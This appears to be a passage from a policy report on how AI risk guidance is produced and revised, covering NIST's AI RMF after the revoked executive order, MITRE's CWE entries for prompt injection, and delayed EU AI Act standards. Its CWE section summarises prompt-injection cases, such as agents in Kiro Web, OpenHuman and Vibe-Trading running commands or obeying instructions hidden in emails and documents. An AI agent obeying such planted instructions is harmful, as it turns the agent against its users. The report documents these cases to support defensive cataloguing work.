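President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later, he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his administration's policy.

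The profile stayed in place after the order ended. In its request for comments, NIST had cited both the order and the statute that sets out the agency's general functions, so it could keep publishing voluntary guidance without the order. The profile had never been binding, so no company's legal duties changed when the order ended.

The profile's text still depends on the order in places, however. At the start, NIST explains that it wrote the profile under the order, which is also the source of its definitions of generative AI and "dual-use foundation models". In December 2025, the abstract on the profile's publication page still cited the order (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024). NIST did edit its main web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, which in January 2025 described the profile as written partly to fulfil the order. By June 2026, NIST had removed that description, along with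 a notice about the State Department's profile on AI and human rights.

The revocation may have mattered more for future editions. The order gave the profile a sponsor in the White House, which could have asked for an update. But nobody had required one even before the revocation. NIST says its task under the order was to "develop a companion resource", and it finished that in July 2024.

### The instruction to remove topics

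In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to revise the AI RMF by removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The reasons for this request were unrelated to how well the framework worked.

More than a year later, in August 2026, NIST's online copy of the framework carried a notice that a revised version was "in progress". There is no sign that NIST has published one since. The notice repeats the White House's instruction but has no timetable or mention of a public draft. NIST may also be making technical improvements, which the framework was due for, but it has not announced any. Users therefore don't know whether the next version will reflect three years of experience or mainly the deletions.

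The instruction would affect at least one substantive recommendation. Under one category of the framework, organisations should prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks, and have diverse teams inform their decisions. The reasoning is that people with different backgrounds and skills will notice different problems. NIST could keep the advice about skills and drop the rest, but that would be different advice, and users should know that no new evidence had prompted the change.

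The White House named only the framework, but the generative AI profile covers the three topics at greater length. Its 12 risks include one on misinformation and disinformation, one on bias, and one on environmental effects. On environmental effects, NIST compares the carbon emissions from training a single LLM with those from 300 return flights across the United States. If NIST edits only the framework, the two documents will no longer match. Extending the instruction to the profile would mean rewriting or removing parts of those three risks.

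The White House defends the change as a protection of free speech, arguing in the Action Plan that AI systems should respect freedom of expression and that government policy should not interfere with it. On this view, a federal agency that treats misinformation as a risk encourages companies to suppress lawful opinions. Defenders can also point out that the earlier text had political origins too. President Biden ordered the profile, and NIST took its definition of "information integrity" from a 2022 White House plan. An elected government may reasonably want its agencies' guidance to follow its policy.

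Civil rights groups' comments on NIST's draft benchmark guide showed that they want NIST to go in the opposite direction. A lending system that treats applicants unfairly because of their race harms them whether or not NIST's guidance covers the problem, and a lender may be slower to look for it if NIST removes it from the guidance. Deleting a topic also doesn't correct what NIST wrote about it. If NIST had overstated the danger of misinformation, it could have published better evidence and a narrower definition.

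A further objection holds whatever one thinks of the three topics. The framework owes much of its good reputation to the wide consultation on version 1.0. If a later government can remove parts of the text without a similar consultation, companies have less reason to treat the framework as neutral, and the next government may put the same parts back. Each reversal would make companies read new text and update their procedures without making their systems any safer. Some state laws also refer to the framework, so people outside NIST would have to decide which version counts.

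Free speech is a serious concern, and NIST can't ignore the elected officials it answers to. But ordering it to delete words is a poor way to revise a technical document, because that settles the result before anyone has examined the evidence. NIST could limit the damage by publishing the revision as a draft and giving the reason for each change in the table of changes it promised in version 1.0. Users could then adopt the technical changes even if they disagreed with the political ones.

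### What NIST has worked on since

NIST is still writing AI guidance. On 7 April 2026, it announced a new AI RMF profile for critical infrastructure, such as power grids. So far the profile is a two-page document, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026). It is meant to cover systems that must behave predictably and fail safely, often alongside old equipment spread over many sites. Examples include AI agents that respond to cyberattacks and systems that monitor a plant for conditions their developers did not test them in.

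Stanley also worked on the generative AI profile, so some experience will carry over. On its *Concept Note* page, NIST invites operators and suppliers to join a mailing list and informal discussions. It has not given a date for a draft. If the new profile takes as long from concept paper to final version as the AI RMF did, it will appear in May 2027.

A second document, the Cyber AI Profile, is further along but late. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, an older guide to managing security risks, to AI, so it is not an AI RMF profile despite the similar name. NIST published a draft, took comments and held three online working sessions in April and May 2026. That May, Victoria Pillitteri, a manager at NIST, expected its release "sometime this summer" if the agency approved it, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). In November,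 NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

NIST has kept its classification of attacks on machine learning more up to date. It issued editions for 2023 and 2025 and released a draft of the next one on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft concentrates on attacks on AI agents and indexes them separately. Advocates of early publication hope for this kind of ordinary technical revision, and here it comes from the same agency under the same administration.

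| Document | Origin | State in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI RMF 1.0 | Act of Congress, 2020 | Revision in progress since at least June |
| Generative AI profile | Executive order of 2023, since revoked | No revision |
| Critical infrastructure profile | NIST's technology strategy | Concept note |
| Cybersecurity Framework profile for AI | Discussions with security specialists | Draft, with comments under review |
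| Classification of attacks | NIST's research on machine learning | Draft of a third edition |

### Deadlines, money and politics

People outside NIST set the publication deadlines for both the framework and the generative AI profile. NIST missed the first by less than a month and met the second to the day. Nobody outside the agency set a deadline for revising either document. NIST's own target is 2028, so it could keep its promise and still leave the framework unchanged for five years.

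Deadlines can't be the whole explanation, because NIST has revised its classification of attacks without a deadline. That document has a narrower subject, and each new kind of attack gives its writers something specific to add. Putting the year in the title may also help, since readers notice when an edition is old. The document also has little to do with diversity or climate change, so politicians have less reason to intervene. These are guesses from a handful of documents, and NIST has not explained why it updates some and not others.

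There is even less evidence that a shortage of staff or funds has delayed the revision. The warning in the roadmap shows only that NIST foresaw such a shortage. Still, writers preparing a new profile for critical infrastructure have less time to update an old one. An agency with fixed resources may also get more credit for new guidance than for correcting what it has already published.

NIST has acted on some political instructions much faster than others. On 30 September 2026, a day after an executive order promoted the term "super intelligence", it updated its AI programme's page to use the term. But more than a year after NIST was told to edit the framework, there was still no new version. A political order can determine what a revision contains without speeding it up, and uncertainty about the next order may discourage staff from starting other changes.

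NIST made most of its corrections while the documents were still drafts. This supports publishing drafts early, because companies and civil rights groups could see the text and object before NIST finalized it. It gives less support to publishing a final version early and relying on the agency to fix it later. A legislature that wants guidance quickly could reduce the problem by setting a date for the second version when it orders the first, and by requiring NIST to seek public comment on the revision. The White House could still ask for changes, but the framework's users could contest them.

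## What a cautious catalogue gains and loses: the CWE entries on AI

OWASP put prompt injection on its list in May 2023, eight months after the attack got its name. MITRE took 26 months to add it to CWE. MITRE had some reason to be slower. Analysts write CWE numbers into vulnerability records and scanning tools report them, so MITRE can't later give a number to a different flaw. When MITRE retired three entries in October 2026, it added "DEPRECATED" to their titles and kept them in the catalogue. OWASP's label LLM06, by contrast, has meant four different risks since 2023.

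MITRE also has to work out which flaw in a product makes a danger possible. This is harder than OWASP's task, because OWASP can list a danger as soon as its contributors recognise it.

### The flaw and the attack

In SQL injection, the attack is the command someone types, and the weakness is that the program builds its own commands from user input without first making it harmless. CWE catalogues only the weakness, which developers can remove even though they can't stop people from trying the attack.

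CWE lists "prompt injection" as another name for entry 1427, formally titled "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". MITRE classes it as a kind of command injection, a family that includes attacks on an operating system's command line. The title implies that a developer could neutralise the input properly, but MITRE writes in the same entry that there is "often no way for the model to differentiate" malicious instructions from legitimate ones (reproduced by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre in CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*). The title therefore still reflects the early comparison with SQL injection, even though MITRE published it thirteen months after OWASP dropped its advice on filtering prompts.

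Flaws in AI systems are also hard to locate because these systems mix control and data, as Fordyce and Farris wrote for Cisco. A programmer can point to the line of code where a database query goes wrong, but if a chatbot obeys an instruction hidden in a web page, the fault could lie in how the developer assembled the prompt, in the model's training, or in how someone connected the model to other software. MITRE lists all three among the points where CWE-1427 can arise.

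Amazon's Kiro Web, a hosted service for programming with AI agents, had a flaw of this kind. In November 2026, Amazon disclosed that an attacker might be able to run commands in a subscriber's development environment by getting an agent to repeat crafted text. The attack worked only with certain models, and Amazon named five, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Amazon classified the flaw under two CWE entries, the one for operating system command injection and CWE-1427.

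MITRE thinks that AI researchers may make too much of the missing boundary between control and data. *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* explains that CWE describes most flaws by the product's insecure behaviour, whether that behaviour comes from the design, the code, the configuration or the data. Such a description is enough for filing a report, since an analyst can record what Kiro Web allowed without knowing why some models complied. It helps less with repairs, because a developer can rewrite code but can seldom retrain another company's model.

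In April 2026, after many discussions in its AI Working Group, MITRE said it still found it "difficult to distinguish common AI/ML related attacks from the underlying weaknesses". One reason it gave is that much of the latest research is about attacks. A test file that MITRE (2026) prepared for CWE's new data format before releasing version 5.0 includes the label "Attack-Focused" for alternative names. That label would suit "prompt injection" well, but MITRE did not change the alternative names in CWE-1427 in version 5.0.

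### Where the 26 months went

Before 2024, the CWE entry closest to prompt injection was number 1039, which covers systems that recognise images or sounds and can be made to misidentify them by altering the input. In February 2023, a user of the question-and-answer site Security Stack Exchange asked which entry to use for prompt injection against models such as GPT-3, and suggested that 1039 might do. Entry 1039 fits badly because a chatbot that carries out a malicious instruction has usually interpreted the words correctly. The question's only answer came after MITRE had published two newer entries, 1426 and 1427.

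CWE-1426 covers products that fail to check a generative model's output before using it. MITRE has since added one more AI-specific weakness, CWE-1434, for models whose settings produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs. The dates come from MITRE's *News & Events* (2024, 2025, 2026) and a MITRE announcement (2025).

| CWE version | Date | Main AI changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.15 | 16 July 2024 | New entry CWE-1426; prompt injection appears as an example under command injection |
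| 4.16 | 19 November 2024 | New entry CWE-1427 |
| 4.17 | 3 April 2025 | Major updates to CWE-1039 |
| 4.18 | 9 September 2025 | New entry CWE-1434 |
| 4.20 | 30 April 2026 | View 1448, which collects AI-related weaknesses, with categories 1446 and 1447 |
| 5.0 | 28 October 2026 | New notes on CWE-1426; entries can refer to AI stages such as training and prompting |

MITRE did not spend all of the 26 months deliberating. The content history of CWE-1427 names two people who had already sent in proposals on prompt injection, one on 27 March 2023 and the other on 22 August. MITRE used parts of both. But it credits the main submission to Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian, who sent it on 21 June 2024. The time divides roughly like this:

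| Period | Length |
| --- | --- |
| From the naming of prompt injection to the first proposal | 6 months |
| From the first proposal to Rattray's submission | 15 months |
| From Rattray's submission to publication | 5 months |

MITRE invited people to join its AI Working Group on 10 June 2024, eleven days before Rattray's submission. The group discussed the entry at several meetings, and MITRE published it in November. The long middle period seems to have come from the lack of a group responsible for AI, although MITRE may have discussed the earlier proposals internally. People who favour waiting can fairly describe the last five months as careful work, but probably not the fifteen months before them.

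If MITRE had handled the first proposal at the later pace, CWE-1427 would have appeared around the end of August 2023, the month in which OWASP released version 1.0 of its list. Outsiders could also have made more use of the waiting time if they could have followed the drafts, but MITRE did not make its repository of proposed entries fully public until April 2025.

Vendors were still involved in the slower process. Praetorian had a part in the entry, and Robust Intelligence, an AI security company that Cisco bought, has a place in the working group's leadership. Cisco ends its article about the group by inviting readers to try its own AI security product.

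### What the warnings were for

MITRE published CWE-1426 with a warning that discourages analysts from mapping vulnerabilities to it, because the entry might change in major ways. This middle position between publishing early and waiting let readers study the description at once, while MITRE tried to keep the number out of permanent records until the meaning was settled.

The warning was probably still in force in late 2026. MITRE's *Differences between Version 4.15 and Version 4.16* shows no change to the entry in the next release. In version 5.0, MITRE revised the entry's notes on maintenance and research gaps but not its mapping instructions.

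The major changes have not altered the definition of CWE-1426, which had the same wording in April 2026 as in July 2024, and MITRE did not change the description in version 5.0. MITRE has also kept the original definition of CWE-1427. It has modified that entry four times, but only to update references, examples, links to other entries and a technical classification.

Advocates of waiting could take the stable wording as a sign that MITRE got the definitions right before publishing them. That may be true of CWE-1427, but it is less convincing for CWE-1426, which MITRE itself expected to change. MITRE also still reports that research on AI weaknesses is at an early stage. Perhaps nobody yet knows what a better definition would be, in which case waiting longer to publish would not have helped.

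CWE-1039, the older entry, has changed more. MITRE made major updates to it in 2025 and edited its description again in version 5.0. The second edit may have been part of a general cleanup, because MITRE made major changes to 1,179 entries in that release.

In category 1446, which groups the four AI-specific weaknesses, MITRE warns that it will probably update the list often. In the only major release since then, version 5.0, MITRE added sixteen weaknesses to the catalogue but put none of them in this group. It also changed every "category" to a "grouping" so that people would not confuse categories with classes, which are broad kinds of weakness. This change would have broken some of the tools that read CWE data, so MITRE published a parallel version 4.21 in the old format on the same day.

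### How analysts use the numbers

MITRE labels CWE-1427 "Incomplete" but allows analysts to map vulnerabilities to it in CVE, a public catalogue that gives each reported vulnerability its own numbered record. In early December 2026, CIRCL listed 32 CVE records that used CWE-1427. A smaller collection, vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, had 17 in November. Both numbers are tiny compared with the 31,770 records in the single year of data that MITRE used to rank the most dangerous weaknesses in 2024.

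Some companies adopted CWE-1427 quickly. In April 2024, when CWE had no suitable entry, GitLab reserved a CVE number for a vulnerability that let attackers use prompt injection to read private issues. It published the record in February 2025, less than three months after CWE-1427 appeared, and classified the vulnerability under it. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* also includes three Salesforce records from November 2025 whose descriptions contain little beyond the CWE title, the general type of attack and the affected product. A shared catalogue makes such short reports understandable, but they don't give outsiders enough detail to check whether the company chose the right entry.

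At least two records seem to be misfiled under CWE-1427. IBM assigned that number to a flaw in its IBM i operating system, in which a program calls a library without specifying where to find it, so that a user's own code could run with administrator rights. Johnson Controls has a similar record for software that could load an attacker's file before the real one. Neither flaw involves LLMs. CWE's number for a flaw in how a program searches for files is 427, so somebody probably chose 1427 by mistake, which a more careful definition would not have prevented.

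A more serious doubt is whether other records belong under CWE-1427. MITRE cautions that the entry may be the wrong choice for jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to ignore its safety rules, and for prompts that take in text from untrusted third parties. The second case can include indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read later, such as an email. Yet four of the ten CWE-1427 records that vuln.today summarises are explicitly about indirect prompt injection. One concerns OpenHuman, an assistant whose background agents could obey instructions in a message an attacker sent to the user's Gmail or Slack account.

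The analysts didn't break a rule, because MITRE says only that another weakness "might" be the cause and doesn't name one. In the same entry, MITRE also tells readers to treat any outside source that may contain untrusted data as potentially malicious, which suggests that indirect injection belongs there. If MITRE wants analysts to separate the two cases, it needs to give the second its own CWE number.

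It is unclear how far analysts obey the stronger warning on CWE-1426, though counting the CVE records that cite it would help to find out. MITRE's experience with other entries gives some reason to doubt that they do. It has discouraged people from mapping to categories since 2019, yet it still gives "Frequent Misuse" as a reason for prohibiting the use of category 1446, which it created in 2026. In a podcast that May, members of its team said that choosing discouraged entries is a common mistake. CWE users may therefore be treating its warnings much as the internet industry treats the IETF's "Proposed Standard" label.

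### Whether the delay did harm

MITRE's best defence is that many AI vulnerabilities are ordinary software flaws that analysts already had CWE numbers for. Of the 17 weaknesses in view 1448, CWE classes 13 solely as general flaws, also found in products without AI. These include running commands from untrusted text, failing to check permissions, and running software with more privileges than it needs. MITRE now gives "Excessive Agency", the name of the third risk on the current OWASP list, as another term for the last of these.

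Vibe-Trading, an AI agent that reads documents and trading records, shows how much this defence explains. An attacker could plant an instruction in a document and have the agent run it as a command. The product also passed the model's commands to the operating system without asking for approval, accepted messages from people who had not logged in, and ran with full administrator rights by default. Engineers knew how to fix these three flaws before ChatGPT was released, and although fixing them would not have prevented prompt injection, it would have greatly limited the damage.

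A developer in 2023 could have found entries for such flaws in CWE, so the missing number probably did that developer little harm. But the developer would still have had to realise that a model's output is as untrustworthy as a stranger's input. MITRE only began adding generative AI examples to its older entries, including those on SQL injection and code injection, in July 2024, so anyone who relied on CWE alone before then would have had little help in realising this.

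The delay did more harm to the statistics. Analysts who recorded a prompt injection before November 2024 had to give it another CWE number or none, so counts based on those records will be too low unless someone relabels them. Even now, an analyst may reasonably record only the ordinary flaw that let the attack do damage. A database compiled exactly as MITRE advises could therefore contain few cases of prompt injection, however often attackers use it. OWASP drew many of its incidents from public vulnerability databases, so this may be one more reason prompt injection ranked low in its data.

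MITRE's distinction between general and AI-specific flaws also needs work. In April 2026, MITRE listed CWE-1426, CWE-1427 and CWE-1434 in both categories, although it describes the general category as flaws that often appear in products without AI. A product without an LLM can't have a flaw in its LLM prompts. At least the first two entries were still in both categories in version 5.0.

MITRE's care brought some precision. In CWE-1427, it tells developers to look at how their product builds prompts and warns them that jailbreaking may have a different cause. A few months of argument over what a number means is reasonable, since the number stays in the records permanently. The fifteen months before Rattray's submission are harder to justify. MITRE could have published a draft entry on prompt injection in 2023 with the same warning it later attached to CWE-1426. If the definition had turned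 out badly, it could have retired the number, as it has with dozens of others.

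## When law waits for standards: the European Union

Lawmakers wrote the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems in general terms and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The standards were late, and in 2026 lawmakers postponed the rules. By contrast, nobody's legal duties depended on the CWE entry for prompt injection, which MITRE took 26 months to add.

A high-risk system is one that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that screens job applicants or helps the police. Its provider has to manage the risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and make the system accurate enough. The European Commission has requested standards in ten such areas, according to its *General FAQ*. By early December 2026, it had approved a standard in only one.

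### From the Commission's request to legal effect

The Commission starts the process with a request that names the legal requirements the standards should cover. For AI, CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021. Its experts join through their national standards bodies and write the drafts in working groups. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but they do not write the text or vote. There were seven of them when the Commission replied to an inquiry opened in September 2025 by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

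Once a draft is ready, the national bodies hold a twelve-week public enquiry, in which they collect comments from anyone in their country and vote on the text. JTC 21 then works through the comments, and the national bodies hold a Formal Vote on the final version.

Commission officials assess the finished standard, checking, for example, that the wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices and that other people could repeat the tests. If they are satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, with an annex that matches its clauses to the law. From then on, a regulator who doubts a system built to the standard has to prove that the system breaks the law. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

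EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have, is the only standard to have completed all these steps. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* gives the date of the request, and CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the date the Formal Vote ended. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* gives the dates of the enquiry, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives the dates of adoption and citation.

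| Stage of EN 18286 | Ended | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the Commission's request of 22 May 2023 to the start of the enquiry | 30 October 2025 | 892 |
| Public enquiry | 22 January 2026 | 84 |
| Answering comments and Formal Vote | 11 June 2026 | 140 |
| Adoption by CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 | 31 |
| Commission's assessment and citation | 14 October 2026 | 94 |

The process took 1,241 days, or almost 41 months. Nearly three-quarters of that time passed before the enquiry opened. The enquiry, comments, vote and adoption together took about a fifth, so faster ballots could have saved only months.

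### How the deadlines slipped

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, more than a year before the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. That April, CEN and CENELEC said the work would probably continue into 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*).

The Commission replaced its request in the second quarter of 2025 and moved the deadline to August 2026, when the rules would start. Even if JTC 21 had met the new deadline, the Commission would have had no time to assess the standards and providers no time to adopt them. By September 2025, the committee expected to deliver only the first of its standards in the second half of 2026, according to its presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025).

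CEN and CENELEC then tried to speed up the work. On 30 September 2025, they stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). In October, they asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip the Formal Vote if the enquiry vote was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) states that JTC 21 would then address the enquiry comments in the standard's next version.

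If the Commission cited a standard with an unanswered objection, a provider could rely on the disputed clause until somebody revised it. Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, but still held a Formal Vote on EN 18286.

Three other important CEN-CENELEC drafts reached the enquiry stage in May 2026: *AI Risk Management* (2026), *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which covers logging, and *prEN 18282* (2026), which covers cybersecurity.

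| Standard | Subject | Latest known stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to enquiry in May 2026; German comment period ended on 11 November |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent to enquiry on 7 May 2026; publication planned for 12 January 2027 |

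The October measures were meant to make the standards available by the end of 2026, but the planned date for the cybersecurity standard is already later. Its enquiry began more than eight months behind schedule.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reported that the proposal tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards. If the standards were late, providers would have had more time, but only until a final date for each kind of system, when the rules would have applied even without standards. Before that date, the start of the rules could have depended on the committee's progress, so a company that disliked the rules could have delayed them by prolonging the drafting.

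Parliament and the Council dropped the link to standards and kept only the final dates. They approved the amendments in June 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), it came into force three days later. That was only six days before the high-risk rules would have applied.

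The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The rules for high-risk AI built into products now apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of one year. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives both new dates.

Fixed dates give companies less reason to stall, if they believe lawmakers won't move them again. The schedule is still tight. If CEN and CENELEC adopt the cybersecurity standard on 12 January 2027 and the Commission takes 94 days to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, providers of stand-alone systems will have about seven and a half months to apply it. The Commission is preparing guidelines in case standards are not ready by the 2027 deadline, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*.

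### The Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. Those rules began to apply on 2 August 2025 (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 10*, 2025). JTC 21 was working on high-risk systems, so developers of general-purpose models had no harmonised standard to follow. Instead, they got a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply. Its drafters finished it within months, in July 2025, and AI companies signed it.

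The Code may have been finished so much faster partly because companies fight less over a text that carries less official weight, as Simcoe's study of the IETF suggests. Signing the Code brings no presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards can provide. But the Code also didn't need approval from national standards bodies, and it covers a different subject, so the comparison can't show how much its weaker legal status mattered.

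Parts of the Code needed further explanation, including its eighth commitment, which requires a company to decide who is responsible for managing the most serious risks from its models. It must assign four roles: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. In October 2026, 15 months after the Code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) set out how companies should interpret this commitment. It examines the commitment's wording, context and purpose, much as a lawyer would interpret a statute, and adds a checklist.

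This drawback is reasonable to accept for having the Code in time. Companies could start assigning responsibilities in 2025 and adjust the details later, which they couldn't have done with a document still in committee. However, the Code filled the gap only for general-purpose models. A company that sells hiring software could not use it to show compliance with the high-risk rules.

### What providers of high-risk systems could use

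ISO and IEC had already published a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. The Commission decided that it couldn't serve as the quality management standard for the Act because its concept of risk and overall purpose were too different from the Act's. ISO's management standards mainly help an organisation reach its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect other people from harm. A provider could still use ISO/IEC 42001 to organise its work, but doing so would not create a presumption that it complied with the Act.

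Informal guidance was also available. The OWASP AI Exchange, a free security guide, gives developers countermeasures they can apply immediately, and its editors say it shaped both ISO/IEC 27090 and the EU's draft security standard. If the editors are right, publishing early is compatible with waiting for a formal standard, because a committee can use what volunteers have already written.

No public statement from ISO, IEC or CEN-CENELEC seems to confirm the claim. The public record for prEN 18282 identifies the drafting group, Working Group 5 of JTC 21, but not the contributors. CEN and CENELEC also keep working documents confidential, so outsiders can't trace a passage to the person who proposed it.

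The claim is still plausible, since OWASP describes a partnership with the formal standards bodies. Now that prEN 18282 has gone to public enquiry, researchers could compare it with dated versions of the AI Exchange. Matching passages that appeared first in the AI Exchange would support the editors' claim, although both texts could have drawn on a third source. Without such a comparison, the claim is weak evidence that early guidance improves formal standards.

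Even a large contribution from OWASP would not have given companies early access to the EU standard. Experts assign CEN and CENELEC the right to exploit their contributions, but can keep using their own text if that doesn't harm the joint work. OWASP gives its guide away, whereas DIN, the German standards body, sells the draft on risk management from €173.40 (*AI Risk Management*, 2026).

### Why the standards took so long

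JTC 21 told the Council that reaching agreement among so many interests took time. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reports that the committee received many comments when it held internal ballots on two drafts in June 2025. Because the standards have legal effect, every participant has a reason to argue over the wording, though disagreement was only one cause of the delay.

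JTC 21 also started before the AI Act became law, and it spent about two years working from a request based on the bill. The Commission made that request in May 2023, but the Act was not published in the Official Journal until July 2024. The Commission notified a draft of its new request only in January 2025, according to its *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*, and adopted the final version around the time the original deadline passed.

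The Commission and the committee also had different ideas about what the standards should contain. In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together. JTC 21 had also declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024). That gave the committee more control over the text but probably meant it had more to write.

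People from more than 20 countries took part in JTC 21, but many of the experts who joined were new to drafting standards. The decision to give six late drafts to a small group of active experts suggests that relatively few people could finish them. The same people may also have had too many projects, which would explain why CEN and CENELEC paused new ones.

The late request probably explains much of the delay up to mid-2025, because no committee could have finished standards for a law that was still changing. It explains less of the delay since then, because the text of the Act was settled, yet the committee still needed a year to send most of its main drafts to enquiry.

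### What the delay prevented and whom it cost

People who favour waiting can point to the Commission's review of February 2025, in which officials found faults in the draft standards. If the Commission had cited those drafts in April to meet the deadline, regulators would have had to presume that systems built to them complied with the law. The Commission was careful for the same reason when it rejected ISO/IEC 42001. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) later concluded that the Commission's review of standards is meaningful.

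Meanwhile, providers had to prepare for August 2026 without knowing what regulators would accept. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that companies were worried about the lack of standards and guidelines. They could have complied without a harmonised standard, but each would have had to make its own case that it met the law's requirements, which is harder for a small company.

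The postponement spared providers this problem but shifted much of the burden to the people the rules protect. Someone unfairly rejected by hiring software in early 2027 will not have the protection of the high-risk rules, though other laws, such as those against discrimination, will still apply. Nobody has measured how much harm the extra 16 months will do, but the delay is a real drawback of making a law depend on standards that don't exist yet.

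The EU could have reduced this problem by publishing the drafts earlier, without giving them any legal effect. According to the AI Standards Hub, until the first enquiry, people outside the committee needed inside access to follow its progress, or had to piece it together from minutes and draft work programmes. Providers could have used public drafts to start preparing, and outsiders could have pointed out faults while the committee was still writing.

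Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, wanted JTC 21's working documents and its experts' affiliations made public. It argued that large technology companies dominated the committee. The Commission replied that, in a survey of the committee's working groups, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Outsiders can't easily check either claim, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

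The Commission refused to support general disclosure, arguing that a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished version and that releasing preparatory material would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. But the lack of legal effect would also make early publication fairly safe. A provider that followed a bad draft would gain no presumption of compliance, and JTC 21 could correct the text before the standard conferred one. On 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

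## Who uses early drafts, and whether it helps

An early draft prevents harm only if people read it, act on it and avoid a failure as a result. Evidence that a document is useful can come at four levels: access (people obtained the text), reference (a law, a tool or another document cites it), practice (organisations act differently because of it) and outcome (they then suffer fewer or smaller harms). For AI guidance, there is plenty of evidence of access and reference and very little of changed practice, and there seems to be none of reduced harm.

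### Downloads and members

People downloaded the 2026 OWASP list more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project, which also counts over 30,000 members on LinkedIn. These figures show that many people had heard of the project, but very little else. Some of the downloads probably came from students, journalists and companies that sell security products, and one person can download the list more than once. People can also join a LinkedIn group with one click, without reading the list. Nobody knows how many developers build on LLMs, so 10,000 careful readers could be a large or a tiny share of the people who need it.

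It would be more useful to know how many people still download the 2025 edition now that it is out of date. The case for publishing early depends on readers switching to the corrected text, and OWASP could check its own records to see whether they do.

Jason Rebholz, chief executive of Evoke Security, one of the project's sponsors, offers better evidence that early guidance filled a gap. He recalls that when he looked into the security of agents early on, OWASP's research was "one of the only resources that existed". Sponsors can be expected to praise what they pay for, but his claim is specific and fits the shortage of guidance that others described at the time.

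*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) calls the AI RMF widely recognised, but cites earlier research suggesting that awareness exceeds adoption.

### Laws and tools that cite the guidance

The clearest use of an early draft is still the US health department's July 2023 security advisory, which cited version 0.5 of the OWASP list. Finished guidance is cited more often. For example, CWE's entry for prompt injection appears in a few dozen public vulnerability records.

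A reference matters most when it is in a law. At least three US states have written NIST's guidance into legislation: the Texas Legislature in *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the Montana Legislature in *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) and the Colorado General Assembly in *SB205* (2024), cited here as amended before its final passage. One of these states has since voted to remove the guidance.

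| State | Guidance cited | Version | What the guidance does | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | Generative AI profile, or another recognised framework | "Most recent" | Forms part of a defence against liability | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Montana | AI RMF, an ISO/IEC standard, or another recognised framework | "Latest" | Operators of critical infrastructure must consider it | In the state's 2025 code |
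| Colorado | AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent framework | "Latest" | Helps to decide whether a company's risk programme is reasonable | Replacement law drops the reference from 1 January 2027 |

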